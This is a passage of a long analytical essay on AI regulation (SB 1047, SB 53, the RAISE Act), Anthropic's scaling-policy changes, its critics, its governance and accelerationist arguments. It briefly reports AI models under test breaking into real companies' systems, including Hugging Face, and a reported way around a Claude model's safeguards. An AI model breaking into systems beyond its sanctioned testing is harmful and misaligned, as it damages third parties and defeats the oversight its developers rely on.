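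New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, later became a target of the industry's election spending.

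Both governors kept the disclosure requirements and reduced the penalties for breaking the law. A $1 million fine is too small to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so these laws rely on embarrassment, employees who speak up, and officials who read what the companies publish.

### The argument over federal rules

The companies' usual objection in 2024 was that the federal government should regulate AI, and Wiener agreed. He said he probably wouldn't have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted (LAist's *California's Big AI Regulation Bill*), and the bill gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted. The remaining disagreement was about what to do until Congress acted. OpenAI pointed to bills in Congress and agreements the Biden administration had made, while Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time.

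In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. They offered no federal safety rules to replace those laws, and the Senate struck the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones.

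These attempts help separate two motives that looked the same in 2024. A company that dislikes complying with fifty different laws should want one good federal law and be wary of cancelling state laws before it exists, while a company that dislikes regulation should welcome the cancellation even with no federal law to follow. OpenAI's 2025 campaign against state rules looks more like the second motive, but its later support for the Illinois legislation doesn't fit. It may have changed its mind, or decided that state laws were coming anyway and that it should help choose which ones other states copied.

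### What each legal tool assumes

When legislators choose a legal tool, they also make an assumption about why companies might do harm. If labs and the public want the same thing and only lack information, publishing guidance and sharing test results should be enough. Much of SB 53 rests on this hope, since people can't correct a poor safety plan until they have seen it. But even requiring disclosure implies some conflict, because the requirement would be unnecessary if companies would publish the same information voluntarily.

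In his letter to Newsom, Amodei argued that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He therefore also wanted "harder incentives", such as liability for catastrophes. His proposal was a form of mechanism design, and it would have made his own company liable too.

Audits and whistleblower protection go further, because they guard against the possibility that a company knows about a danger and hides it. SB 1047 required developers to let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, which helps managers who don't know about a problem. It also required developers to let employees go straight to the state, for cases in which managers know about a problem and want to keep it secret.

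A subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, is more adversarial still. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News said the agency had reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change the design of its models. A subpoena shows that officials weren't willing to rely on what a company volunteered, but it isn't evidence that the company broke the law.

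The inquiry also casts some doubt on Anthropic's 2024 claim that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety protocols. The FTC has long had the power to pursue deceptive business practices, but it lacked a reason, or perhaps the inclination, to investigate.

Officials often combine both views of the labs. In a statement on the veto, Senator Scott Wiener praised the labs' "admirable commitments" and added that voluntary promises from industry "rarely work out well for the public". Newsom called California's AI companies pioneers, then asked for severe consequences for "bad actors". Neither accused the leading labs of acting in bad faith, but Wiener wanted a law that would still work if they did.

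### Regulators under the same two theories

People disagree about regulators much as they disagree about companies. A mistake theorist worries that officials don't know enough. OpenAI argued that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understand AI's security risks, neither would have enough of them. One critic told SC Media that it had taken the government more than 20 years to notice how much data Facebook and Google were collecting, and asked who would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

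A conflict theorist worries about what officials want. The original bill would have funded the Frontier Model Division through developers' fees and fines, giving the division a motive to find violations. A16z objected that the division would have almost unlimited discretion to redefine which models the law covered. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might capture the regulator and use it to protect their own power. Alexander's story about Newsom's donors applies the same kind of explanation to a governor.

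SB 1047 was meant to guard against both problems. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds, with seats reserved for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and one for a member of the AI industry. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But the labs pay many of their staff partly in shares, so this rule would have excluded many of the people who knew most about the models, unless they sold their shares first.

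## Anthropic's safety commitments and the dispute over its motives

Anthropic came closer to supporting SB 1047 than OpenAI, Google or Meta did, but many people in AI safety had expected more. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues had left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they would put safety first. Their early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money funds Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk. Rationalists who judge Anthropic are judging friends, former housemates and donors. These ties can make them too charitable, or make them feel betrayed by things that would not bother them at Google.

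### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic originally justified its existence by arguing that some safety research requires very capable models. In 2023 it publicly admitted that this was a difficult trade-off. Building such models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the best. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and it started releasing Claude once the best public models had nearly caught up. The company also said publicly early on that it shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than everyone else, but it did not promise in any of these statements that it would never release the best model.

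Some people came away from private conversations believing that Anthropic had made a firmer commitment. Moskovitz believed that it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only the second-best, waiting for someone else to release a better model first. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed a third person with such an impression, Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, which had also invested in Anthropic.

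The first two generations of Claude fitted that description. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier, and later releases did so routinely. When a LessWrong user asked some employees about this, they said that staying back had once been a priority but never a commitment. The user listed possible explanations, including that listeners had read too much into vague remarks, that Amodei had changed his mind without saying so, and that he had lied to them or to himself. The user thought it hardly mattered which was true, because in nearly every case an investor should put less trust in Amodei's next reassurance.

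Only the listeners have publicly described these conversations, but they agree on the main point, and one of them had invested in the company. Amodei probably did leave them with that impression, though it is unclear whether he promised anything. Anthropic also gave up little while the restraint lasted, since Claude 2 was well behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and the company had no frontier model to hold back.

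### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level combines a capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, with the safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop until they were. Amodei hoped competitors would feel pressure to copy the policy and governments would eventually turn it into law.

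The policy resembled mechanism design, except that Anthropic wrote the rules, judged whether it had followed them, and could change them, which it did several times over the next two years. In the first version, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A later version left this out, and critics could find no announcement of the change. Anthropic had also promised in the first version to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. It dropped the second promise in October 2024 and acknowledged this only in the change log of the following version. In May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard no longer covered theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by employees with access to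 the systems that process them.

Evan Hubinger, who then led the team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, rejected a claim that the company had never specified its ASL-4 thresholds. He said that the current policy specified them for weapons and for AI research, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release. If so, dropping the earlier promise made little practical difference that time. When Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's commitments "have held up pretty well", according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

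In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment, which was to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Kaplan had remarked that halting alone would help nobody, and Anthropic's argument went further. The company argued that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer study the strongest models or influence what the rest do. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

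That argument was just as available in 2023, since a promise to pause unilaterally matters only if rivals carry on. The evidence about whether others would follow had changed since then. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written similar policies, but no government had made them binding in the form Amodei wanted. In the assurance game described earlier, where each lab does best by matching the other, a lab would sincerely conclude from this that it had to keep going, but a lab that had always meant to keep going would give the same explanation.

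One employee who joined in 2021 had written down what would make him quit, including the company severely or wilfully violating the policy or misleading the public about it. After the February change, a LessWrong user asked him what could now count as a violation. The user argued that the company would never have to break the policy if it could rewrite it whenever it became burdensome.

### The critics of 2025

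A 2025 LessWrong post argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists", people who sped AI up while giving flawed safety reasons for it. It cited Amodei's time at OpenAI, when he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips at once of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Researchers then considered a few dozen chips large-scale. The post argued that this, and then starting a second company that competed on capabilities, brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing Anthropic did afterwards could make up for it.

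The author admitted leaving out Anthropic's positive contributions, and assumed that nobody will ever be able to control artificial general intelligence well enough to stay safe. Anyone who accepts that assumption will condemn almost any lab, even one with honest staff. The employee with the written red lines thought the post was one-sided and many of its factual claims were wrong, but said he had no time to reply in detail.

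Tallinn replied that Anthropic's founders would easily have found the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and that he spends what he earns from AI on AI safety. But he accepted that it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI invests in it, and said that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and early LessWrong contributor, had turned down the chance to invest for that reason, and because owning a stake might bias what he thought and said about the company. Dai seems to have taken motivated reasoning more seriously than most, since he avoided the incentive instead of trusting himself to resist it.

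The Effective Altruism Forum post focused more on honesty. It reported that some of Anthropic's severance agreements barred people from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. OpenAI's similar terms became public in May 2024, but Anthropic did nothing publicly about its own terms until Oliver Habryka disclosed them that July. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, then said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie". Neel Nanda, who had signed such an agreement, confirmed that it explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence or terms.

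The post also objected to a public statement by Jack Clark, another co-founder, that New York's RAISE Act posed a real risk to smaller companies because it could fine them millions of dollars for minor violations. The bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power, so it did not cover smaller companies. The post argued that someone in Clark's job should have known the threshold, and that the error helped his employer.

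The post's worst allegations about private lobbying rest on unnamed sources. The post conceded that other AI companies had behaved worse, but attributed Anthropic's better conduct entirely to its need to look good to its own staff. That may be right, and if so, employees who care about safety are a real check on the company. The post advised them to use this influence and to write down beforehand what evidence would persuade them to leave.

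### Elmore's break and the November statement

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, gave up on persuading the people around her. She said on the Effective Altruism Forum that she had been hypocritical to call others deluded for trying to change AI companies from within while she was trying to do the same with effective altruism. She said that from then on she would work with effective altruists only on PauseAI's terms and wouldn't be friends with anyone who worked at a lab. Lab employees could still come to her with damaging information or for help in leaving.

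One person who had donated $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, replied that it was unwise to write off people like that. Another cited a survey in which only 5% of the forum's users wanted to accelerate AI and about 60% wanted to stop it, whether permanently, immediately or after a specific event. A defender answered that Elmore meant people who think the labs may well kill everyone and yet stay friendly with them or take their salaries. Given the survey results, there could be many such people, since many forum users have friends in the industry. Shunning them might make lab jobs less respectable, as Alexander had imagined in 2022, but it also separates Elmore from people who already agree with her about what should happen.

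The Center for AI Safety organised the November 2026 statement that Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon both signed. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the Center cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its pause commitments. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so its reputation for safety was especially valuable to it.

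The range of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks. Verdon wants AI developed faster, so he can agree with Soares that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation without agreeing that the danger is real, and his signature doesn't show that Anthropic is moving too fast. The charge of inconsistency is stronger because it relies on what the company has said and done rather than on a theory of anyone's character.

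### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Alexander set out the main defence in July 2026, after AI models under test at the labs had broken into real companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he guessed that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, and thought even that figure was too high. The staff would find jobs elsewhere and the cloud providers would rent their chips to other customers, so the leading project might end up with more staff and more chips. The most careful lab would also lose its influence over policy, and its example would discourage others from listening to people worried about AI. He thought individual labs should instead say explicitly that they support a coordinated slowdown.

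If dangerous AI is five years away, slowing progress by 10% would delay it by just over half a year. Whether that delay is worth giving up a lab's influence depends on how the lab would use that influence. It also depends on Alexander's guess, which covers only the lab's own contribution to progress. The guess leaves out how a second serious competitor changes the behaviour of the first, which was the subject of Hoffman's 2017 argument against OpenAI.

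When Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, called on Anthropic's staff to stop deferring to Amodei, a commenter responded with an argument long familiar on LessWrong. The company's leaders had no reason to want an extra dollar if misaligned AI would kill them too, the commenter argued. Everyone was "on the same ship", so critics had some chance of convincing them in a good-faith debate. The commenter also estimated that the world spends $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, so a company that adds similar amounts to both should speed up safety far more. Adding $1 billion to each, for instance, would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by 0.5%.

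The arithmetic is correct, but it is the wrong comparison for a frontier lab, which spends far more on capabilities than on safety and whose successes make rivals spend more too. Lab leaders share the danger, but even those who fear for their own lives may accept risks that are much too high for everyone else.

One commenter on the 2025 posts offered another defence, arguing that if people who worry about AI risk refuse capabilities jobs, people who don't worry will first take their place, and any slowdown will come later and be smaller. Most of Anthropic's critics would answer that the worried people who took those jobs at OpenAI didn't noticeably restrain it.

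Much of this rests on the premise that the rest of the world won't stop developing AI. Hubinger encountered this premise repeatedly when he asked in *evhub's Shortform* what Anthropic should do differently. One respondent wanted Anthropic to publish a plan for a pause, covering who would decide, on what evidence, and how the company would pay its bills. AI companies raise money on the promise of future profits, and a long pause would destroy that promise, so the respondent suggested finding income that doesn't depend on ever more capable models. In its first scaling policy, Anthropic had promised to prepare for this problem.

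Hubinger himself suggested a law requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research. He thought inspectors could verify this more easily than other kinds of slowdown, because many employees know how a lab uses its chips. A commenter put numbers on it:

| Use of a lab's computing power | Required share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60% |
| Safety research inside the lab, open to the public | 15% |
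| Safety research by outsiders with access to the latest models | 10% |
| Anything else, including large training runs | 15% |

The commenter estimated that labs were spending about 50% on the last category, and guessed that progress would slow to roughly half its current speed. Another user asked why Hubinger didn't ask governments for a global stop, and whether anyone had published a careful argument that one was impossible. A third user, defending the labs' reasoning, didn't know of any. He said people assumed a stop was very hard, which put the burden of proof on those proposing it. That seems too easy on Anthropic. It gave up its most important promise because others wouldn't stop, so it should be able to show in detail why governments couldn't make them stop.

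### Joe Carlsmith takes the job

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to work on Claude's character. He had been at Open Philanthropy since 2019, where he came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that he thought companies like Anthropic were building technology that had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that people who worry about this can do valuable work inside such companies, and he saw deciding how Claude should behave as an opportunity to do so.

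Carlsmith already shared his critics' beliefs about the danger, so they could not correct him on that. Elmore called him a sellout and dismissed his post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, as "grade A cope". Carlsmith had anticipated the charge. He planned to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave and would be fine if his Anthropic shares lost their value, but he recognised some continuing risk that his incentives would be distorted. A reader asked in the comments why he would accept shares at all, when his job might one day require him to conclude that releasing a model was unsafe.

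Carlsmith's precaution makes it easier for him to resign once he has decided that something is wrong. It does less about the possibility that he never decides this, and Kulveit thinks incentives usually work on intelligent people by keeping them from reaching such conclusions. Still, most people in the industry don't discuss their conflicts of interest in public, and someone who only wanted money would have had little reason to publish a long post inviting this sort of scrutiny.

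### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had supplied Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through the software company Palantir since 2024. Hubinger defended this at the time, saying that anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously has to deal with the US government and can't simply block it from using AI. The contracts allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept Anthropic's bans on uses such as designing weapons.

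In February 2026, the month it dropped its pause commitments, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of Claude. It wouldn't give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors.

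While the outcome of the dispute was still uncertain, a LessWrong user published a theory that it could test. According to the theory, safety work at frontier labs is a set of shallow habits in organisations that really pursue power. Staff and perhaps leaders sincerely believe in these habits, and the lab tolerates them as long as they require little sacrifice. When a habit seriously threatens the lab's power, the lab weakens or abandons it, and the people involved either find a justification or leave. The user cited OpenAI's Superalignment team, which never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, and the history of Anthropic's scaling policy.

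The author asked for counterexamples from the previous four years and could think of only one, the Pentagon dispute. He expected Anthropic to give in eventually, or the government to destroy it. He said he would think better of the company if the partnership continued on Anthropic's terms, without the company quietly giving in later, or if Anthropic lost the partnership at great cost and survived as a frontier lab.

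Something close to the second has happened, although how much Anthropic lost is debatable. It lost government work, but its refusal may have attracted customers and staff, and by September it was preparing a share sale that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Another reader had already offered a more cynical interpretation, that Anthropic was asserting its own power over the government and showing that nobody could tell it how to align its models. If both giving in and refusing count as evidence that a lab wants power, the theory no longer predicts anything. The version its author committed to beforehand was better, but the evidence so far goes against its claim that safety always gives way.

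Other replies offered more exceptions. OpenAI's board fired Altman, though he was reinstated five days later. Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board, but according to the commenter Google didn't honor the agreement. Nobody mentioned Anthropic's decision in 2022 to keep Claude for research, months before ChatGPT came to dominate the market. That decision may have cost Anthropic a lot of money, though nobody knew then how much a chatbot would be worth.

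One critic refined the theory by arguing that capabilities teams don't much mind losing 5% of their computing power to safety research, which barely affects them, but hate anything that delays a release. Safety researchers can therefore get a great deal from a lab as long as they don't slow it down, which the critic considered a good trade for both sides. Someone replied that this arrangement was a public relations shield that let safety teams do whatever they liked except the thing that mattered. The two agreed about the facts. If they are right, labs give up safety measures that would slow them down, and the way to test a lab is to see whether it keeps its commitments when they would delay it.

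The government ran its own test in June 2026. *AI #173* recounts that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the White House about a way around the safeguards on the newly released Claude Fable 5. When officials telephoned Amodei, he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down instead of doing so. They complained that he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough, and used export controls to shut down both Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Amodei may have been right about the technical question, but as chief executive he also had a commercial interest in keeping his newest product available.

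### Counting Anthropic's changes

The direction-of-error test, when applied to Anthropic, should include decisions that went against the company's interest as well as those its critics cite.

| When | What Anthropic did | For or against its interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kept the first Claude for research | Against |
| March 2024 | Released a frontier model after leaving investors with the impression that it wouldn't | For |
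| July 2024 | Began removing its non-disparagement terms | Against, but only after exposure |
| After 2023 | Dropped its promise to prepare its finances for a pause | For |
| October 2024 | Dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance | For |
| May 2025 | Narrowed its protection against theft by insiders | For |
| 2025 | Asked for laws limited to transparency, having called for mandatory testing in 2023 | For |
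| February 2026 | Dropped its commitment to pause alone | For |
| February 2026 | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Against |
| Summer 2026 | Paused some training after its models attacked real systems | Against |
| June to November 2026 | Asked for laws on testing, audits and the speed of AI research | Against, though they would bind rivals too |

Six of the eleven entries favoured Anthropic, about the number expected by chance, but the entries aren't equally informative. The July 2024 change came after Habryka had embarrassed the company. The laws would slow everyone, and a company near the front may like a rule that keeps its competitors behind. Nolan reported that OpenAI also paused training, and that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

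All four changes to the scaling policy loosened it. If each had been equally likely to tighten or loosen the policy, the probability of that would be 1 in 16. This exaggerates how unlikely the pattern is, because critics chose which changes to list and had less reason to include additions such as the risk reports. Competition could also be the single cause of all four.

The promises that Anthropic kept after they became expensive reveal more about its motives. It kept its limits on military use and a smaller promise to its staff. Anthropic used to give charities three dollars for every dollar of shares an employee donated. When it cut this to one dollar for people who joined after about mid-2024, earlier employees kept the old rate. Most of the commitments it didn't keep would have slowed the company down. Meeting the original security standard, for example, might have delayed Opus 4. This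 pattern fits the theory that Anthropic compromises on safety when safety would slow it down better than the theory that it always compromises, or that its commitments are worthless. The training pause of 2026 is an exception to both theories, but Anthropic paused while governments and its own employees were watching it closely.

Amodei has since argued for slower AI development. In June 2026, he announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and promised substantial money to support it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily.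 The principles include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

This is what a lab should ask for if it is in an assurance game, since it needs a way to check on its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei keeps opening with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that things will go well if everyone does their job. Amodei's comparison of safety to good workmanship also favours the company that thinks its own work is the best.

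### Whether to resign

Amodei published the September essay days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had attacked OpenAI as well. Other researchers who resigned over safety had usually stayed long enough to collect their shares, so his resignation is better evidence of sincerity than most of theirs.

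Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped colleagues justify pushing on. He considered the labs' safety work too weak for the pressure it was under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he never called it fake. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

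Senior colleagues agreed with much of this. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) observed that the two agreed on the problem but not on what to do about it. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. In paddo's view, the remaining disagreement was over who gets to be in control.

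The persuasion test gives an unusually clear result here. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had similar information and similar fears, but Coxon left Anthropic, Hubinger stayed to do safety research, and Amodei continued to run the company. It isn't obvious that more evidence about the danger would have changed any of their decisions. They may still have disagreed about the factual question of whether Anthropic's rivals would stop if it did, and about what a person owes the world if those rivals wouldn't.

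Samuel Marks gave the case for staying in a thread replying to Coxon, which The Code reproduced. He said that he works at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely, and that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down. That July, he had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. More than 1,300 others at the frontier labs had also signed it, including co-founders of Anthropic, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. It is odd for founders to petition for a slowdown of work they direct, unless they believe they can't slow down alone.

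Coxon wanted his former colleagues to do more than sign. He asked whether they should quietly keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. A single resignation changes very little. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had resigned that February with a letter about the pressure to set aside one's values, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mostly made fun of how vague it was. But OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision within days in 2023 by threatening to leave together. Employees of the frontier labs could presumably demand a slowdown in the same way, but doing so would put the value of their shares at risk, whereas the 2023 threat protected it.

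### Who controls Anthropic

Critics had long doubted whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could restrain the company as intended. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it gradually gained the right to choose most of the board. The Effective Altruism Forum post complained that outsiders could not tell whether directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive, and that one of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, had shown no notable interest in catastrophic risk. On LessWrong, the employee who had written down his red lines maintained that the trust had formal control. A sceptic replied that Anthropic's leaders had a lot of influence over whom the trust appointed, and that it had been slow to use its powers.

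According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its members may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. That control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

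Public shareholders will therefore have almost no say, and they can't replace a board that delays a profitable model. If Anthropic races, its founders can't use the common excuse that shareholders outvoted them. But the company is still under pressure to race, because it has to raise money for chips and pays many of its employees partly in shares. A trust that dismissed Amodei against the wishes of the staff could end up in the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023.

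The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing the controlling vote. How much this weakens their incentive to race depends on what they care about. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $10 billion and a delay would reduce their value by 1%, or $100 million. If he cares only about his own wealth, he loses $20 million, a fifth of what he would have lost without the pledge. If he cares just as much about the charities, he counts the full $100 million as a loss, and may feel worse about it because the money might have paid for malaria nets or AI safety research. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of his shares said that other employees' donations mattered far more to him than his personal wealth, so he would have had nearly as much reason to want the company to succeed if he had owned nothing.

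Selling shares to the public also makes it easier to sue Anthropic over its statements about safety. It was hard to sue over a scaling policy that the company was free to rewrite. But a company going public has to disclose its risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

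## Accelerationists and the AI super PACs

Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to make AI arrive sooner, but he signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic alongside people who fear that AI will kill everyone. Accelerationists are a useful test of how charitable rationalists are, because few accelerationists belong to the rationalists' circle. Some are very rich investors, who in 2025 began spending money to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress, as well as arguing with them.

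### What accelerationists believe

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces effective accelerationism to a May 2022 tweet by Beff Jezos, Verdon's pseudonym. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the movement a basis in physics. They argued that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and use it up, and that living things, especially intelligent ones, do this well. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence that does this for a whole civilisation by moving resources to whoever can use them. They want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

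Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. They argue that regulators reduce variety and work from simple models of an economy that is too chaotic for anyone to predict. They would instead let people find out through the market what a new technology is good for.

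The step from physics to policy is weak. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Fisher's theorem is similarly limited because it describes how quickly selection works, not whether the results are good for anyone. Competition between AI companies favours those best at surviving it, and safety may not help them survive.

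The founders also say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. Beff calls himself a post-humanist and expects that minds will need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. He doesn't worry that these successors might be unconscious, because he thinks conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones.

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of a16z, has more conventional aims. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that growth is progress and that technology is its only lasting source. He thinks central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. He embraces accelerationism by name, and two years later he discussed e/acc's roots in thermodynamics on a podcast (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*). But he thinks the combination of technology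 and markets may be the most pro-human thing there is, and he hopes it will one day support 50 billion people. Someone who fears that AI will replace humanity disagrees with Beff about what to aim for, but may disagree with Andreessen only about what AI will do.

### Facts, values and investments

Two of the accelerationists' factual claims matter most. The first is that people can control AI. A few months before the manifesto, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people own AI and control it "like any other technology". The 2026 break-ins by AI models during testing count against the simplest version of this claim, though an accelerationist can answer that engineers learn from such failures.

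The second is that delay leads to deaths. Andreessen's manifesto calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" if somebody stops the AI from existing. Whether delay leads to more deaths overall depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, but it would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

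Andreessen and his critics could therefore value lives in the same way and still disagree about a pause. Their main dispute is over how dangerous AI is and whether an extra year would make it safer, which are empirical questions. Fortune (2023) raised a different objection, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Most safety proposals target the largest general-purpose models, but scientists use those models too, so limits on them are hard to separate from limits on scientific uses of AI.

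Evidence is less useful in disputes about the accelerationists' values. Andreessen admires risk and "leaps into the unknown", and he would rather leave decisions to people with local knowledge than to officials. A person can hold these values and still accept that central control would sometimes save lives.

Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. This would answer the suspicion that investors get rich at everyone else's expense, but it doesn't show that they take sensible risks. As in the earlier launch example, an investor who receives 2% of the benefits would need to bear 2% of any disaster. In practice investors can usually lose only what they put in, which is far less than 2% of a large enough catastrophe.

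### Builders, Solvers and Cynics

Accelerationists also have a theory of why people oppose them. *Builders, Solvers and Cynics* (Danco, 2025), an essay for a16z, starts from *A Conflict of Visions*, a 1987 book by the economist Thomas Sowell that the firm recommends. Sowell described two views of what people can achieve. In the constrained vision, nobody knows enough to redesign society, so wisdom lies in customs, property rights and working practices that have survived long trial and error. In the unconstrained vision, capable people with enough understanding and a mandate can solve social problems directly. Danco calls people who hold the first view Builders, meaning founders and engineers, and those who hold the second Solvers, meaning planners and regulators. He writes that a16z "unreservedly endorses" the constrained vision, and Andreessen claims it in his manifesto too.

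Danco adds another group, the Cynics, who are mostly online and above all want to avoid looking gullible. Drawing on Freud, he argues that they accuse others of inauthenticity because they feel inauthentic themselves, and that they attack new technology because they can't bear anything unresolved. He thinks AI "doomerism" appeals to them, and worries that Solvers will recruit them against the Builders. He is more hopeful about Solvers, some of whom can tolerate uncertainty as Builders do. He wouldn't bother to argue with Cynics and would just hand them the product and walk away.

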